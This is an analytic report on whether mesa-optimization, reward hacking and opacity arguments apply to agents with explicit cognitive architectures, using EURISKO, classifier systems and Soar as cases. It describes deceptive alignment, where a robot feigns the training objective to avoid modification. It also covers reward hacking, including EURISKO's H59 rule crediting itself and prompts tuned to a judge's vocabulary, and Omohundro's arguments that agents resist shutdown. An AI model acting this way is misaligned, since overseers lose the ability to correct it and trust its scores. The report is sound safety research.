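# Do Standard Alignment Failure Arguments Apply to Agents with Explicit Cognitive Architectures?

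## The three arguments and the kind of agent they are tested on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of the field's worry about advanced systems rests on three arguments. The first is that a trained system may acquire a goal of its own through a process called mesa-optimization. The second concerns reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure that selects its behaviour without doing what its designers wanted. The third concerns opacity, people's inability to tell from a system's internals why it acts as it does.

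People who discuss these arguments today usually have in mind a large neural network, a program whose knowledge is stored in billions of numbers adjusted by training. An older approach is to give an agent an explicit cognitive architecture, in which a programmer designs separate modules, such as memories and a decision procedure, and fixes how they connect. The memories hold facts, rules, goals or plans in a form that a person can read and edit. This approach goes back to the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and it has returned in the 2020s because developers now wrap language models in ordinary code that supplies memory, tools and plans.

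Keeping an agent's goals in a readable file does not automatically make it immune to all three arguments. Each argument has premises, and an architecture can satisfy some of them and violate others.

### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. Planning programs do qualify, since they compare possible plans and pick a good one.

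Training is an optimizer too, since it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the measure it uses the base objective. Sometimes the program that training finds is itself a searcher. That program is then a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. The argument needs three premises:

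1. A base optimizer selects among many possible programs by their score on a base objective.
2. The program it selects carries out a search of its own, guided by an objective represented inside it.
3. No designer wrote that inner objective. Selection looked only at what the program did in training, so any objective that produced good behaviour there could have survived.

If all three hold, the inner objective may differ from the base objective, and the difference may not show until the system faces a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, and training does not favor either objective. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate expertly to the furniture.

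"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training may favour a program that searches over one that has memorised good responses, mainly because the program must handle varied situations. Suppose the base optimizer has a total P of optimization power and must prepare a program for N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. It can use part of that power, f(x), to build a program able to do x units of search whenever it runs. The rest goes into tuning responses in advance and is divided among the N situations, so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the tuning term shrinks towards zero while x stays the same, so the advantage of built-in search grows. The paper calls this a toy model and offers theoretical considerations of this sort rather than a trained example.

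Two of their further remarks apply to agents with explicit architectures, many of which have both a planner and a memory. The first is that hand-written search, such as the tree search in a game-playing program, lowers the benefit of any hidden search that training might produce. The second is that the ability to save and recall information raises that benefit, because a program that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a complicated computation.

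A more alarming version of the argument is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well in training only because bad behaviour would get it changed. It adds three conditions:

1. The system's objective extends beyond the next round of training, so that it has something to lose from modification.
2. The system can model the fact that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
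3. The system expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

The worked example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. The base objective rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change its goal only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its goal unchanged and it reaches B on the other three. Pretending to share the base objective therefore gets the robot to B more often, provided it knows all of these facts, which is a lot to know. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between whether their conditions are possible and whether they are likely.

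### Goal misgeneralization, which needs less

An agent without a hidden search can still end up with the wrong goal through goal misgeneralization, the broader failure in which a system that was rewarded correctly in training pursues a different goal in new situations. This differs from goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as a failure of the training objective to capture what people intended.

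Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure by behaviour. In a new setting, the system is still capable of the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The definition requires no inner search and no internal representation of a goal. It excludes systems that merely break, because the system must remain capable. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, dodging obstacles skilfully and losing points with every sphere. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure that the definition excludes.

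Their most useful example for explicit architectures involves no neural network. An assistant learns a user's taste in flights from two past choices. It describes each flight by cost, stops and whether it flies at night, then looks for three weights that would explain what the user picked. The user dislikes all three features, with true weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flying. But in both past choices, the only non-stop flight left at night and cost more than at least one alternative. The weights +1, −5 and +2 therefore explain the choices just as well, and an assistant that settles on them will look for expensive night flights.

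The whole goal here consists of three readable numbers. Anyone who inspected them would see the plus sign in front of cost and could quickly fix it. The error still occurs because the data fit more than one goal and the learning procedure selected a bad one. Readability makes this error easier to catch but doesn't make it less likely.

Modular design can make misalignment worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two separate models, one of how the world changes and one of which outcomes are valuable. Improving the world model normally makes such an agent more reliable, but if the value model is biased, it makes the agent better at achieving the wrong outcomes.

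### Reward hacking

The argument from reward hacking concerns an evaluator, which is whatever assigns the score, worth, cost or reward that a system uses to select rules, plans or behaviour.

1. The evaluator measures a proxy for what the designers want, and somewhere among the available behaviours it ranks a worse one above a better one.
2. A search is strong enough to find such behaviours, and it favours whatever scores high.

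The wording about ranking comes from the formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, which calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if the proxy scores one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another and the true reward scores them in the opposite order. Suppose a robot's owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen cleaned and cares equally about each. If the owner asks only for a clean attic, the robot will rate cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the instruction is still incomplete, but the robot will never rate a worse result above a better one. An inaccurate score is harmless if it preserves the order, as when a judge adds ten points to every answer.

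Skalse and colleagues then prove that if a system may adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, the only safe proxies are those that order policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. If the set of policies is finite, some imperfect proxies are also safe. A programmer who fixes a short list of rules and actions has imposed something close to that restriction, so explicit architectures may have a real advantage here. The advantage is limited because the theorem guarantees only that some imperfect proxy is safe, and the designer may well have written a different one.

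This definition is strict, since a single badly ranked pair is enough to meet it, however trivial the loss. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* compares the system with a reference policy, the sort of behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the score, to determine how badly the system must do before its behaviour counts as reward hacking. The cases ahead involve gross failures, where the two definitions are unlikely to disagree.

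Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a system can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without understanding it. A procedure that keeps high-scoring candidates and discards the rest will concentrate on the evaluator's mistakes without representing them anywhere. Wahi traces this process through three places where a system can store or apply what it has gained: the weights of a network, a procedure that picks the best of several outputs, and persistent text such as instructions or notes. In one production system, the instructions were revised to include vocabulary the judge favoured. This raised the share of answers whose reasoning the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, though no weights changed and anyone could read the revised instructions. Precision at finding defects, the system's actual job, did not change.

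*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, and as one that widens as the search gets stronger. Some evidence, however, suggests that understanding the evaluator helps a system exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show measurable signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept. The two findings are compatible because a search can be strong either by anticipating the evaluator or by making many attempts. A program that invents and tests rules by trial and error is strong only in the second way.

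### Opacity

Opacity is less a route to failure than a reason why failures would go unnoticed. Its premises are these:

1. People cannot tell from a system's internals why it acts as it does.
2. Watching the system behave does not settle whether its goal is the intended one, so people need to look inside.

The maze agent supports the second premise because it behaved perfectly among red doors, and the robot on the grid supports it more strongly. Hubinger and colleagues add that neural networks are hard to interpret, so it is difficult even to check whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

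The first premise covers three different situations, and it helps to keep them apart because an explicit architecture cures them to very different degrees.

The most familiar difficulty is that a network's representations are unreadable. People can inspect every parameter, but no single number means anything to them. Symbolic memory removes this difficulty wherever it replaces the network.

Readable parts can also be too numerous to follow. One "if these conditions hold, then do this" rule is easy to understand. But when a program has several thousand rules, and each can change the facts that trigger others, a person may understand every rule and still be unable to predict what the program will do next. Rewriting the rules in clearer English would not help, because the difficulty comes from how they interact.

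An agent's readable text may also not be what causes its behaviour. When an agent writes out a plan and then acts, the plan may have steered the action, or the same hidden process may have produced both, in which case editing the plan would change nothing. This doubt arises constantly with agents built on language models, but rarely with traditional rule-based programs, which execute the same rules that a person reads. Even when a stored instruction does affect a language model agent's behaviour, it works only through the model's parameters, so its effect has to be discovered by experiment. Wahi notes that one added line can alter behaviour substantially while a long addition does very little.

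### Where the arguments came from

Not all of these arguments were originally about neural networks, and that affects how much work it takes to apply each one to agents with explicit cognitive architectures.

The early literature dealt with agents that have goals, however they are built. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and protect their goals from change, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. The reasoning is instrumental: a robot whose only goal is to win chess games can't win them while switched off, so avoiding being switched off serves its goal, as would getting more computing power. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, names neural nets, production systems, theorem provers and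 genetic algorithms, and treats the choice among them as irrelevant.

In his talk, Omohundro allows that programmers may at first leave a system's goal implicit in an algorithm. But a system that can foresee modifying itself has a reason to state its present goals clearly, so that later versions keep serving them. Omohundro expects such a system to end up with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number according to how desirable it is. On this view, dangerous agents come to have explicit goals, which is a reason to doubt that an explicit goal is a safeguard. The argument has a demanding premise, that the system can model the future effects of its actions, including what happens if someone turns it off. A program that controls a furnace has a goal in a thin sense but has no such model, so the argument does not apply to it.

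Reward hacking also does not depend on an agent's design. If Omohundro's chess robot counts its wins in an internal register and its utility function is to maximize that count, it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what one wants to happen in the world, which is sound advice but, as the cleaning robot shows, difficult to follow. Skalse and colleagues' examples include an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was meant to generate its own, and universities that rejected their best applicants to appear more selective. Since the argument covers such different systems, it also applies to agents built from production rules.

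The mesa-optimization argument differs because it depends on a setting that Hubinger and colleagues specify, in which nobody programs a model's individual parameters. Without selection among many possible programs, nothing would produce an unwanted search process. Their definitions nonetheless cover more than gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. Their own analogy for a base optimizer is biological evolution, which produced human brains. They also discuss mixed designs, in which programmers write the search by hand and a trained module supplies the objective. This reduces the pressure towards a hidden search but does not guarantee the right objective, because training data cannot determine what the trained module will value in unfamiliar situations.

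The opacity argument is also specific to neural networks, at least when it concerns unreadable representations. The other two forms of opacity can arise without a network, one from a very large number of rules and the other from misleading commentary.

### What an explicit cognitive architecture is

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures and examines 84 of them. It finds that most surveys treat a cognitive architecture as a blueprint for intelligence, meaning a proposal about mental representations and the procedures that operate on them. The two best-known examples, Soar and ACT-R, are long-running projects that build on production rules.

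A production rule pairs a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought the idea into AI, explained it with a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Soar builds an agent from such rules. Perceptions, current goals and intermediate results enter a working memory. Rules whose conditions match its contents propose actions, and rules also rank the proposals. The agent chooses the best one, and further rules carry it out, either by moving something in the world or by changing what is in memory. Then the cycle repeats. ACT-R runs a similar loop but chooses actions differently. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how each fact in ACT-R's memory has an activation level that determines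 how quickly the agent can recall it, and each rule has a utility that changes with experience.

Soar's working memory covers the present, while its long-term memory has three parts: episodic memory for past experience, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for the rules themselves. Sumers and colleagues propose the same division for language agents, which combine language models with ordinary code around them, called the scaffold. They illustrate their framework, CoALA, with an imaginary shopping assistant.

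| Memory | In Soar | In a language agent | In the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Perceptions, goals, intermediate results | Variables that persist between calls to the model | The state of the conversation |
| Episodic | Sequences of past behaviour | Records of earlier decision cycles | Each customer's purchases and past conversations |
| Semantic | Facts about the world | Knowledge about the world and the agent | The items for sale |
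| Procedural | Production rules | The agent's code and the model's weights | Functions that query the other stores |

Sumers and colleagues draw explicitly on the older systems, with Soar as their main example, and argue that a language model is a kind of production system. A production rewrites one string of symbols as another, much as a language model extends a text, with a probability for each possible continuation. If so, the control structures that managed thousands of rules might also manage a language model. CoALA's decision cycle accordingly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, though in many simple agents the model just proposes an action and the scaffold carries it out.

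Architectures with the same layout can still work by different mechanisms. Fan and Lan compared ten historical architectures with dozens of recent systems. They class CoALA as a documented descendant of the older architectures, but found that modern agents often arrived at similar designs independently. They also warn against matching parts by name. A searchable database and ACT-R's memory can both supply a past fact, but the database need not have anything like ACT-R's rules for activation and forgetting. Findings about how the older architectures behave therefore apply to a language agent only where it shares the relevant mechanism.

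The resemblance is weakest in the bottom row of the table. In Soar, procedural memory is a set of rules that people can read. In a language agent, it consists of code, which people can read, and the model's weights, which Sumers and colleagues describe as "billions of uninterpretable parameters". They consider letting an agent write to its own procedural memory significantly riskier than letting it record facts or experiences, since the agent could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. Their shopping assistant can add to its record of customers but can only read the inventory and its own code.

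### Three grades of explicitness, and the test

Agents that fit the definition differ in how much of their behaviour the explicit part controls. The cases fall into three grades.

In a fully symbolic agent, explicit rules determine every decision. People may have written all the rules, or the program may have added some in the same readable form, as Soar does. In a neuro-symbolic system, neural networks turn raw input such as images into symbols, and explicit rules then reason over them. People can inspect this reasoning, but it depends on labels from the networks. The third kind of agent is a language model with a scaffold. Its goals and plans are in ordinary language and the scaffold's code is readable, so some researchers argue that language agents are easier to align than other trained systems. However, most of the judgement happens inside the model.

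Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort architectures differently, into symbolic, emergent (networks throughout) and hybrid. They also report the opinion of John Laird, a leading developer of Soar, that toolkits for building belief-desire-intention agents are not cognitive architectures, because a real architecture must change through development and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks. Such agents still qualify for this report's purposes because their beliefs, desires and intentions occupy designed stores with fixed roles, which is the feature that might block an argument about misalignment.

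An argument applies to an architecture only when all its premises are true of that architecture, so we check the premises in each case. Did selection among many possible programs produce a searcher whose objective nobody wrote? Does some evaluator rank a bad result above a good one, and could a search find that bad result? Can people see why the agent acts and, if not, is the cause unreadable numbers, too much material to read, or text that does not drive behaviour? An agent can still be unsafe when an argument does not apply to it. The flight-booking assistant, for example, had no hidden search and no unreadable parts, but it still booked the worst flight on the list.

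## EURISKO: a readable rule that exploited its own scoring

EURISKO was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived in 1976 and described at length in 1983. It was fully symbolic, with no neural network, and kept its knowledge in labelled records that a person could read. One of the rules it generated received credit for work the rule had not done, so EURISKO is a good first test of whether readable rules protect a system against reward hacking.

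EURISKO grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM (the Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it modified and combined the concepts in search of interesting new ones. It got as far as prime numbers, but after about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, as Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit arithmetic. People could write better ones for arithmetic, but Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, was also interested in young fields with no human experts, so EURISKO would have to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

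### Units, Worth and agendas

Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program built from units, which are records with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for example, has slots for its weapon type, its damage and the person or rule that created the unit. Heuristics are units too. In earlier attempts, each heuristic was two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and altering a block nearly always ruined the rule. Lenat spread the same content over dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small alterations then began to produce sensible new rules.

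Units carry a score called Worth, which runs from 0 to 1000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100, because simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to it. A separate score for how useful the energy gun's unit had been to EURISKO fell only to 400, after the program had spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little. A heuristic exists to be useful to the program, so its score depended heavily on the program's own records of what the heuristic had contributed.

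EURISKO ran three nested loops. It picked a topic, such as number theory or games, and took the top task from that topic's agenda, which ranked tasks by the reasons for doing them. It then gathered heuristics that might help and ran them until they produced nothing more or time ran out. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with higher Worth. Afterwards it reviewed what had happened and updated its records. Even a user's instruction went on the agenda as a task with very high priority, which the program could in principle postpone.

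EURISKO did not separate rules that worked on ships or numbers from rules that worked on other rules. Lenat also represented the control loop as units so that EURISKO could improve its own control code, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". In another experiment, the program worked out what an atom is in Lisp, the language it was written in, and could then damage the Lisp environment it was running in, which Lenat found hard to prevent.

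The program could sometimes correct its own mistakes. It once tried to generalize a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version registered as potentially relevant far more often than H12 had, but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It could make this correction because the failure showed up in its records.

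### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised, and it quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and examined it, but they could not at first understand what made it so good. They had to monitor it closely as it ran to discover that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared.

In Johnson's account, the rule put its name on concepts rather than conjectures. It searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in the slots that recorded their creators. In both accounts, the rule did nothing useful, and its score rose because of work that other rules had done.

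People could read H59 but still had to watch it run to discover the exploit. This was probably because writing a rule's name in a credit slot was routine, and nothing in H59 showed what another part of the program would do with the entry. To see the problem from the code alone, a reader had to consider both parts together.

The kind of self-correction that had caught the bad version of H12 did not catch H59, because EURISKO judged its heuristics by its records, and in those records H59 looked excellent.

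Deleting H59 would not have solved the problem, because the program could produce another rule like it. Lenat reports that this kind of manipulation was particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards in it. The solution was a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Because EURISKO stored its knowledge explicitly, people could read it and the program could edit it. The protected layer was a small part of the code that people could still read but the program could no longer edit. Separating these two properties matters again for today's agents that rewrite their own code. Such a layer can protect the record of which rule discovered what, but it cannot make Worth a good measure of what Lenat wanted. A rule that produced endless trivial conjectures could still do well if the program rated them highly.

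A second bug, unrelated to credit, arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". EURISKO produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to eliminate it early, which ended the problem. If it had been near the end of the list, the program might have deleted most of the heuristics it had discovered, and anyone could have read the instruction that caused the loss.

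### Why shared credit favours such a rule

A small calculation shows how a rule like H59 can come to outscore the rules that produce the useful results. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from EURISKO's own scoring formula.

Suppose four working rules and one free rider all start with a Worth of 500. Each working rule makes ten conjectures, alternately good and bad, so the group produces twenty good ones. A good conjecture moves the Worth of every listed discoverer a tenth of the way towards 1000, and a bad one moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. The free rider makes no conjectures but adds its name to all twenty good ones and none of the bad ones.

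A working rule's score rises from 500 to 550 after its first success, falls to 495 after its first failure, and ends at about 483. The free rider's distance from 1000 shrinks by a tenth twenty times, from 500 to about 61, so its score ends at about 939. After sixty good conjectures, its score would be 999.

The obvious repair, splitting the credit so that two rules named on a conjecture each get half the increase, would still leave the working rules at a disadvantage. The second name appears only on their successes, so they would share the credit for those but still take the full penalty for their failures.

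| Illustration: Worth after twenty good conjectures | Full credit to each name | Credit split between names |
|---|---|---|
| Each working rule | 483 | 397 |
| Free rider | 939 | 821 |

Splitting the credit slows the rise in the free rider's Worth, but it also pushes the Worth of the working rules below its starting level. If the program then prefers rules with high Worth, it gives the free rider more chances to run. None of this requires the free rider to represent its own score or want to raise it.

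### The same weakness in learning classifier systems

EURISKO's credit problem can also occur in learning classifier systems, which John Holland developed from the 1970s onwards. These systems contain a population of "if this, then do that" rules. Rules gain strength from the rewards that follow their actions, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones. When several rules specify the same action and it succeeds, they can all share in the reward. A rule that applies almost everywhere can therefore stay strong by sharing the rewards for successes that more specific rules would have achieved without it.

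Suppose going left earns 1000 in situation A and nothing in situation B, where going right earns 300. If the two situations are equally common, the rule "always go left" earns 500 on average, while the correct rule for B, "go right", earns only 300. A system that favors rules with higher average earnings will go left in B and breed more rules from "always go left", even though that rule is wrong half the time.

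Stewart Wilson's XCS, introduced in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995), changed what counts as a good rule. Each rule predicts the reward it will receive. XCS uses these predictions to choose actions, but it breeds from the rules whose predictions are most accurate. "Always go left" predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time, while the correct rule for B predicts 300 and gets 300, so the correct rule survives even though its reward is modest.

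This deals with the overgeneral rule, but it would not have been enough to stop H59. A rule that adds its name only to high-scoring conjectures receives a dependable reward, which it could predict very well. XCS is protected from a rule like H59 by a more basic feature of classifier systems, which is that their rules choose actions and have no access to the records used to assign credit. EURISKO needed a trustworthy record of which rule had made each discovery before any scoring method could work.

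### How far to trust the story

The best-known evidence for EURISKO's abilities is its success in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets within a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO's fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. The program started from a fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most entrants brought. Its 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons.

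Lenat acknowledges that EURISKO mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Lenat was happy with this because the goal was to win, but the organisers changed the rules to prevent such designs. Like H59, these designs exploited a flawed scoring system, but it was the game's rather than EURISKO's own.

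EURISKO worked on the fleets for 1,300 hours of computing time. About every twelve hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. So much steering makes EURISKO weak evidence that a program could improve itself unaided.

AM had already caused a dispute about what such programs really did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their example of impressive-looking AI programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and complained that its techniques were "somewhat obscure". The published account of AM left doubt about how the program chose its next step, and it summarised many rules in English whose code outsiders could not check.

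Lenat and Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed most of the discrepancies to simplification and misreading, but conceded that the code should have been available. They also argued that AM owed much of its success to its representation. Lisp can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change to one useful definition often produces another useful one. Lenat had already written in the EURISKO paper that, seen this way, AM's success looked more like "a fluke".

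Ken Haase came to a similar view in *Discovery Systems* (1987) after partly reimplementing both programs at MIT. The heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers worked only once, because it could recognise just a few patterns fixed in advance. It produced a class of lists filled with identical symbols, and Lenat himself named that class "Numbers". Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

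For decades outsiders could not read the code to settle such questions. White_Flame relates in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a programmer found it in November 2023 in a public archive of Stanford's old files, where a password had protected it until Lenat's death. White_Flame describes the code as dense and often uncommented. Another programmer got it running with almost no changes, and seveno4's release of *EURISKO* includes instructions for running it. This shows that a working program existed, but neither programmer describes a run in which H59 reappeared. The evidence for that episode is still Lenat's account and Johnson's article, which draws on interviews with Lenat.

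I don't think these doubts do much damage to the H59 story.

They count against large claims for the program's creativity, but adding a name to a list takes very little creativity. If anything, Lenat and Brown's point makes the episode more believable, because a search that makes small changes to short pieces of code will find whatever that code can express briefly, which in EURISKO included a rule crediting itself.

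### Which premises held

Both premises of the reward hacking argument were true of EURISKO. Its evaluator ranked a useless rule above useful ones, and its search, which generated and tested new rules, was strong enough to find the useless one. The search needed neither a neural network nor a planner. Unlike an agent that plans to tamper with its reward, H59 did not predict that signing a conjecture would raise its own Worth.

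The mesa-optimization argument does not apply to H59. EURISKO selected H59 from many possible rules, as the first premise requires, but H59 did not run a search guided by its own objective. The program as a whole did search, using standards that Lenat had largely written.

It is less clear whether the opacity argument applies. H59 contained no unreadable numbers, and the program executed exactly what its text said. But people could not tell from the rule alone why it scored so well, because its score depended on how it interacted with the scoring code. This is a mild form of the difficulty that arises when readable parts interact, and here a single rule was enough to cause it. Lenat knew which rule to watch because it had a score of 999, and he found the explanation by monitoring it closely.

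## Soar: planning by design and rules learned from experience

EURISKO ran into problems partly because its rules could rewrite the program, including the records used to judge which rules did well. Soar, the architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, doesn't give its agents that access. People can read and edit an agent's rules, but the agent cannot examine them. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) explains that Soar's learning mechanism can add new rules but cannot change or delete existing ones.

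Soar agents can plan, which makes them a good test of the mesa-optimization argument. They can also learn, which might reintroduce problems that their design prevents.

### How a Soar agent decides

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes decisions in Soar as choices between operators, which are actions the agent can take in the world (moving a gripper) or in its own memory (adding two numbers). Each rule contributes knowledge about operators, and all the rules that match the situation fire together, whereas many rule-based systems select one rule to fire.

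A robot controlled by Soar might have to build a tower of blocks in a particular place. One rule proposes an operator to move each uncovered block from the top of another block to the table, so three such blocks produce three operators. Another rule rejects any operator that would dismantle the tower. Once Soar has selected an operator, a third rule sends the command to the robot's arm.

Some rules evaluate operators by creating preferences. A preference can mark one operator as better than another, reject an operator or give it a number for its expected reward. A fixed procedure, the same for every Soar agent, combines the preferences and selects an operator. It uses the numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open.

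Soar reaches an impasse when the preferences don't determine what to do next. There may be no proposals, several equally good ones, or a selected operator that no rule can carry out. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace in which it runs the same cycle to resolve the impasse. If the substate reaches an impasse too, Soar opens another substate within it. Motor commands from a substate have to pass through the top state, where other rules can monitor them.

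Planning is one of the things that can happen in a Soar substate, so Soar has no planning module. In Laird's example, a robot must reach a distant room and could start by entering any of several adjacent ones. No rule ranks these moves, so the agent reaches an impasse. In the resulting substate, it uses models of its operators to predict the result of each move and compares the results with the goal. It can look several moves ahead. When it finds a good first move, it passes a preference for it up to the original state, the robot moves, and Soar deletes the substate.

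### Why the planner is not a mesa-optimizer

This agent is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer, because no training process produced its search or its goal. Programmers wrote the rules that propose moves, predict their effects and compare the results. The goal, the desired room, is an entry in working memory that anyone can print out.

Soar creates some goals that nobody gave it. Each impasse produces a new one, such as choosing one of three doors. But these goals exist only to answer a question that came up while the agent was pursuing its original goal, and they disappear once it has an answer.

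Other goals come from instruction. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns tasks from a human teacher, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including what counts as winning and losing. Rosie might misread one of its teacher's sentences and adopt the wrong goal. That would be a failure, but the goal would be stored in symbols that the teacher could correct.

Soar is even further from being capable of deceptive alignment, which requires a system that can model the process selecting it. In his list of capabilities that a general agent should have, Laird answers "no" for a sense of self. Soar agents have no explicit representation of themselves, though they can work out what they would do in a given situation. This offers little reassurance about the future, since Laird considers it a gap to fill.

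A planning agent may be unsafe even though this one argument fails. Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources applies to any agent with a goal and enough foresight, no matter who wrote the goal.

### Chunks with a missing condition

Planning takes time, so Soar can save the results. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) calls this mechanism chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects every fact from outside the substate that those rules tested. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and the result becomes its action. The next time those conditions hold, the chunk fires immediately and there is no impasse.

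Chunking is off by default, so a Soar agent gains no lasting rules this way unless its programmer turns chunking on. Unlike EURISKO's learning, chunking doesn't score rules. It summarizes reasoning that has already taken place, so a useless rule cannot succeed by exploiting an evaluator. Chunking can still go wrong if the summary leaves something out.

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell were already writing about overgeneralization in Soar in 1986. Soar's developers have since rebuilt the mechanism, and Laird describes the new version as ensuring that chunks are correct and no more general than they should be. The manual is more cautious. In Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chunk is correct if it produces exactly what the original reasoning would have produced, and over-general if it can apply where that reasoning would never have occurred. The chapter then lists several ways in which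 bad chunks can still arise:

- The reasoning depended on something being absent from the substate. Soar has no general way to state why it was absent, so the chunk omits the test.
- Preferences affected which operator the agent selected in the substate. By default, the chunk leaves out the reasons behind those preferences.
- The agent recalled a fact from long-term memory directly into the substate. Soar treats the fact as local, so the chunk doesn't require it.
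- The agent reached its result by running out of options, which is hard to express as a condition.
- Several different facts would each have supported the same intermediate conclusion. The original reasoning drew that conclusion once, but the chunk can fire once for each fact.

Soar does not learn from choices that involved chance or numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might give a different result next time. For the other problems, version 9.6.0 has only one optional filter, which rejects chunks that depended on something being absent. In some agents, turning this filter on prevents all learning.

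The manual's sample chunk, from a block-stacking agent, shows how a condition can go missing. It compresses five rule firings into one rule with fourteen conditions. Apart from bookkeeping, the rule is roughly that if the task is to pick up a certain block, nothing is on top of that block, and the gripper is raised, empty and somewhere else, then the agent should move the gripper above the block. The chunk includes the condition that nothing is on top because the rule that proposed the move tested for it.

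Suppose the programmer had put that test in a preference instead. The substate would propose both moving the gripper and clearing the block, and another rule would prefer moving the gripper if the block was already clear. The agent would behave as well as before as long as it reasoned through each case. But with the default settings, Soar would not trace the preference, so the chunk would have no condition requiring the block to be clear. The next time the agent had to pick up a covered block, the chunk would move the gripper to it without clearing it first.

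Every line of that faulty chunk would be readable and look sensible, so a reviewer would have to think of the missing condition to notice the problem. Soar has a tool that records how a chunk was formed, lets people browse the rule firings behind it, and reports whether the reasoning relied on something being absent. Someone still has to suspect the chunk and look it up, but nobody can do anything comparable for a habit that a neural network has learned.

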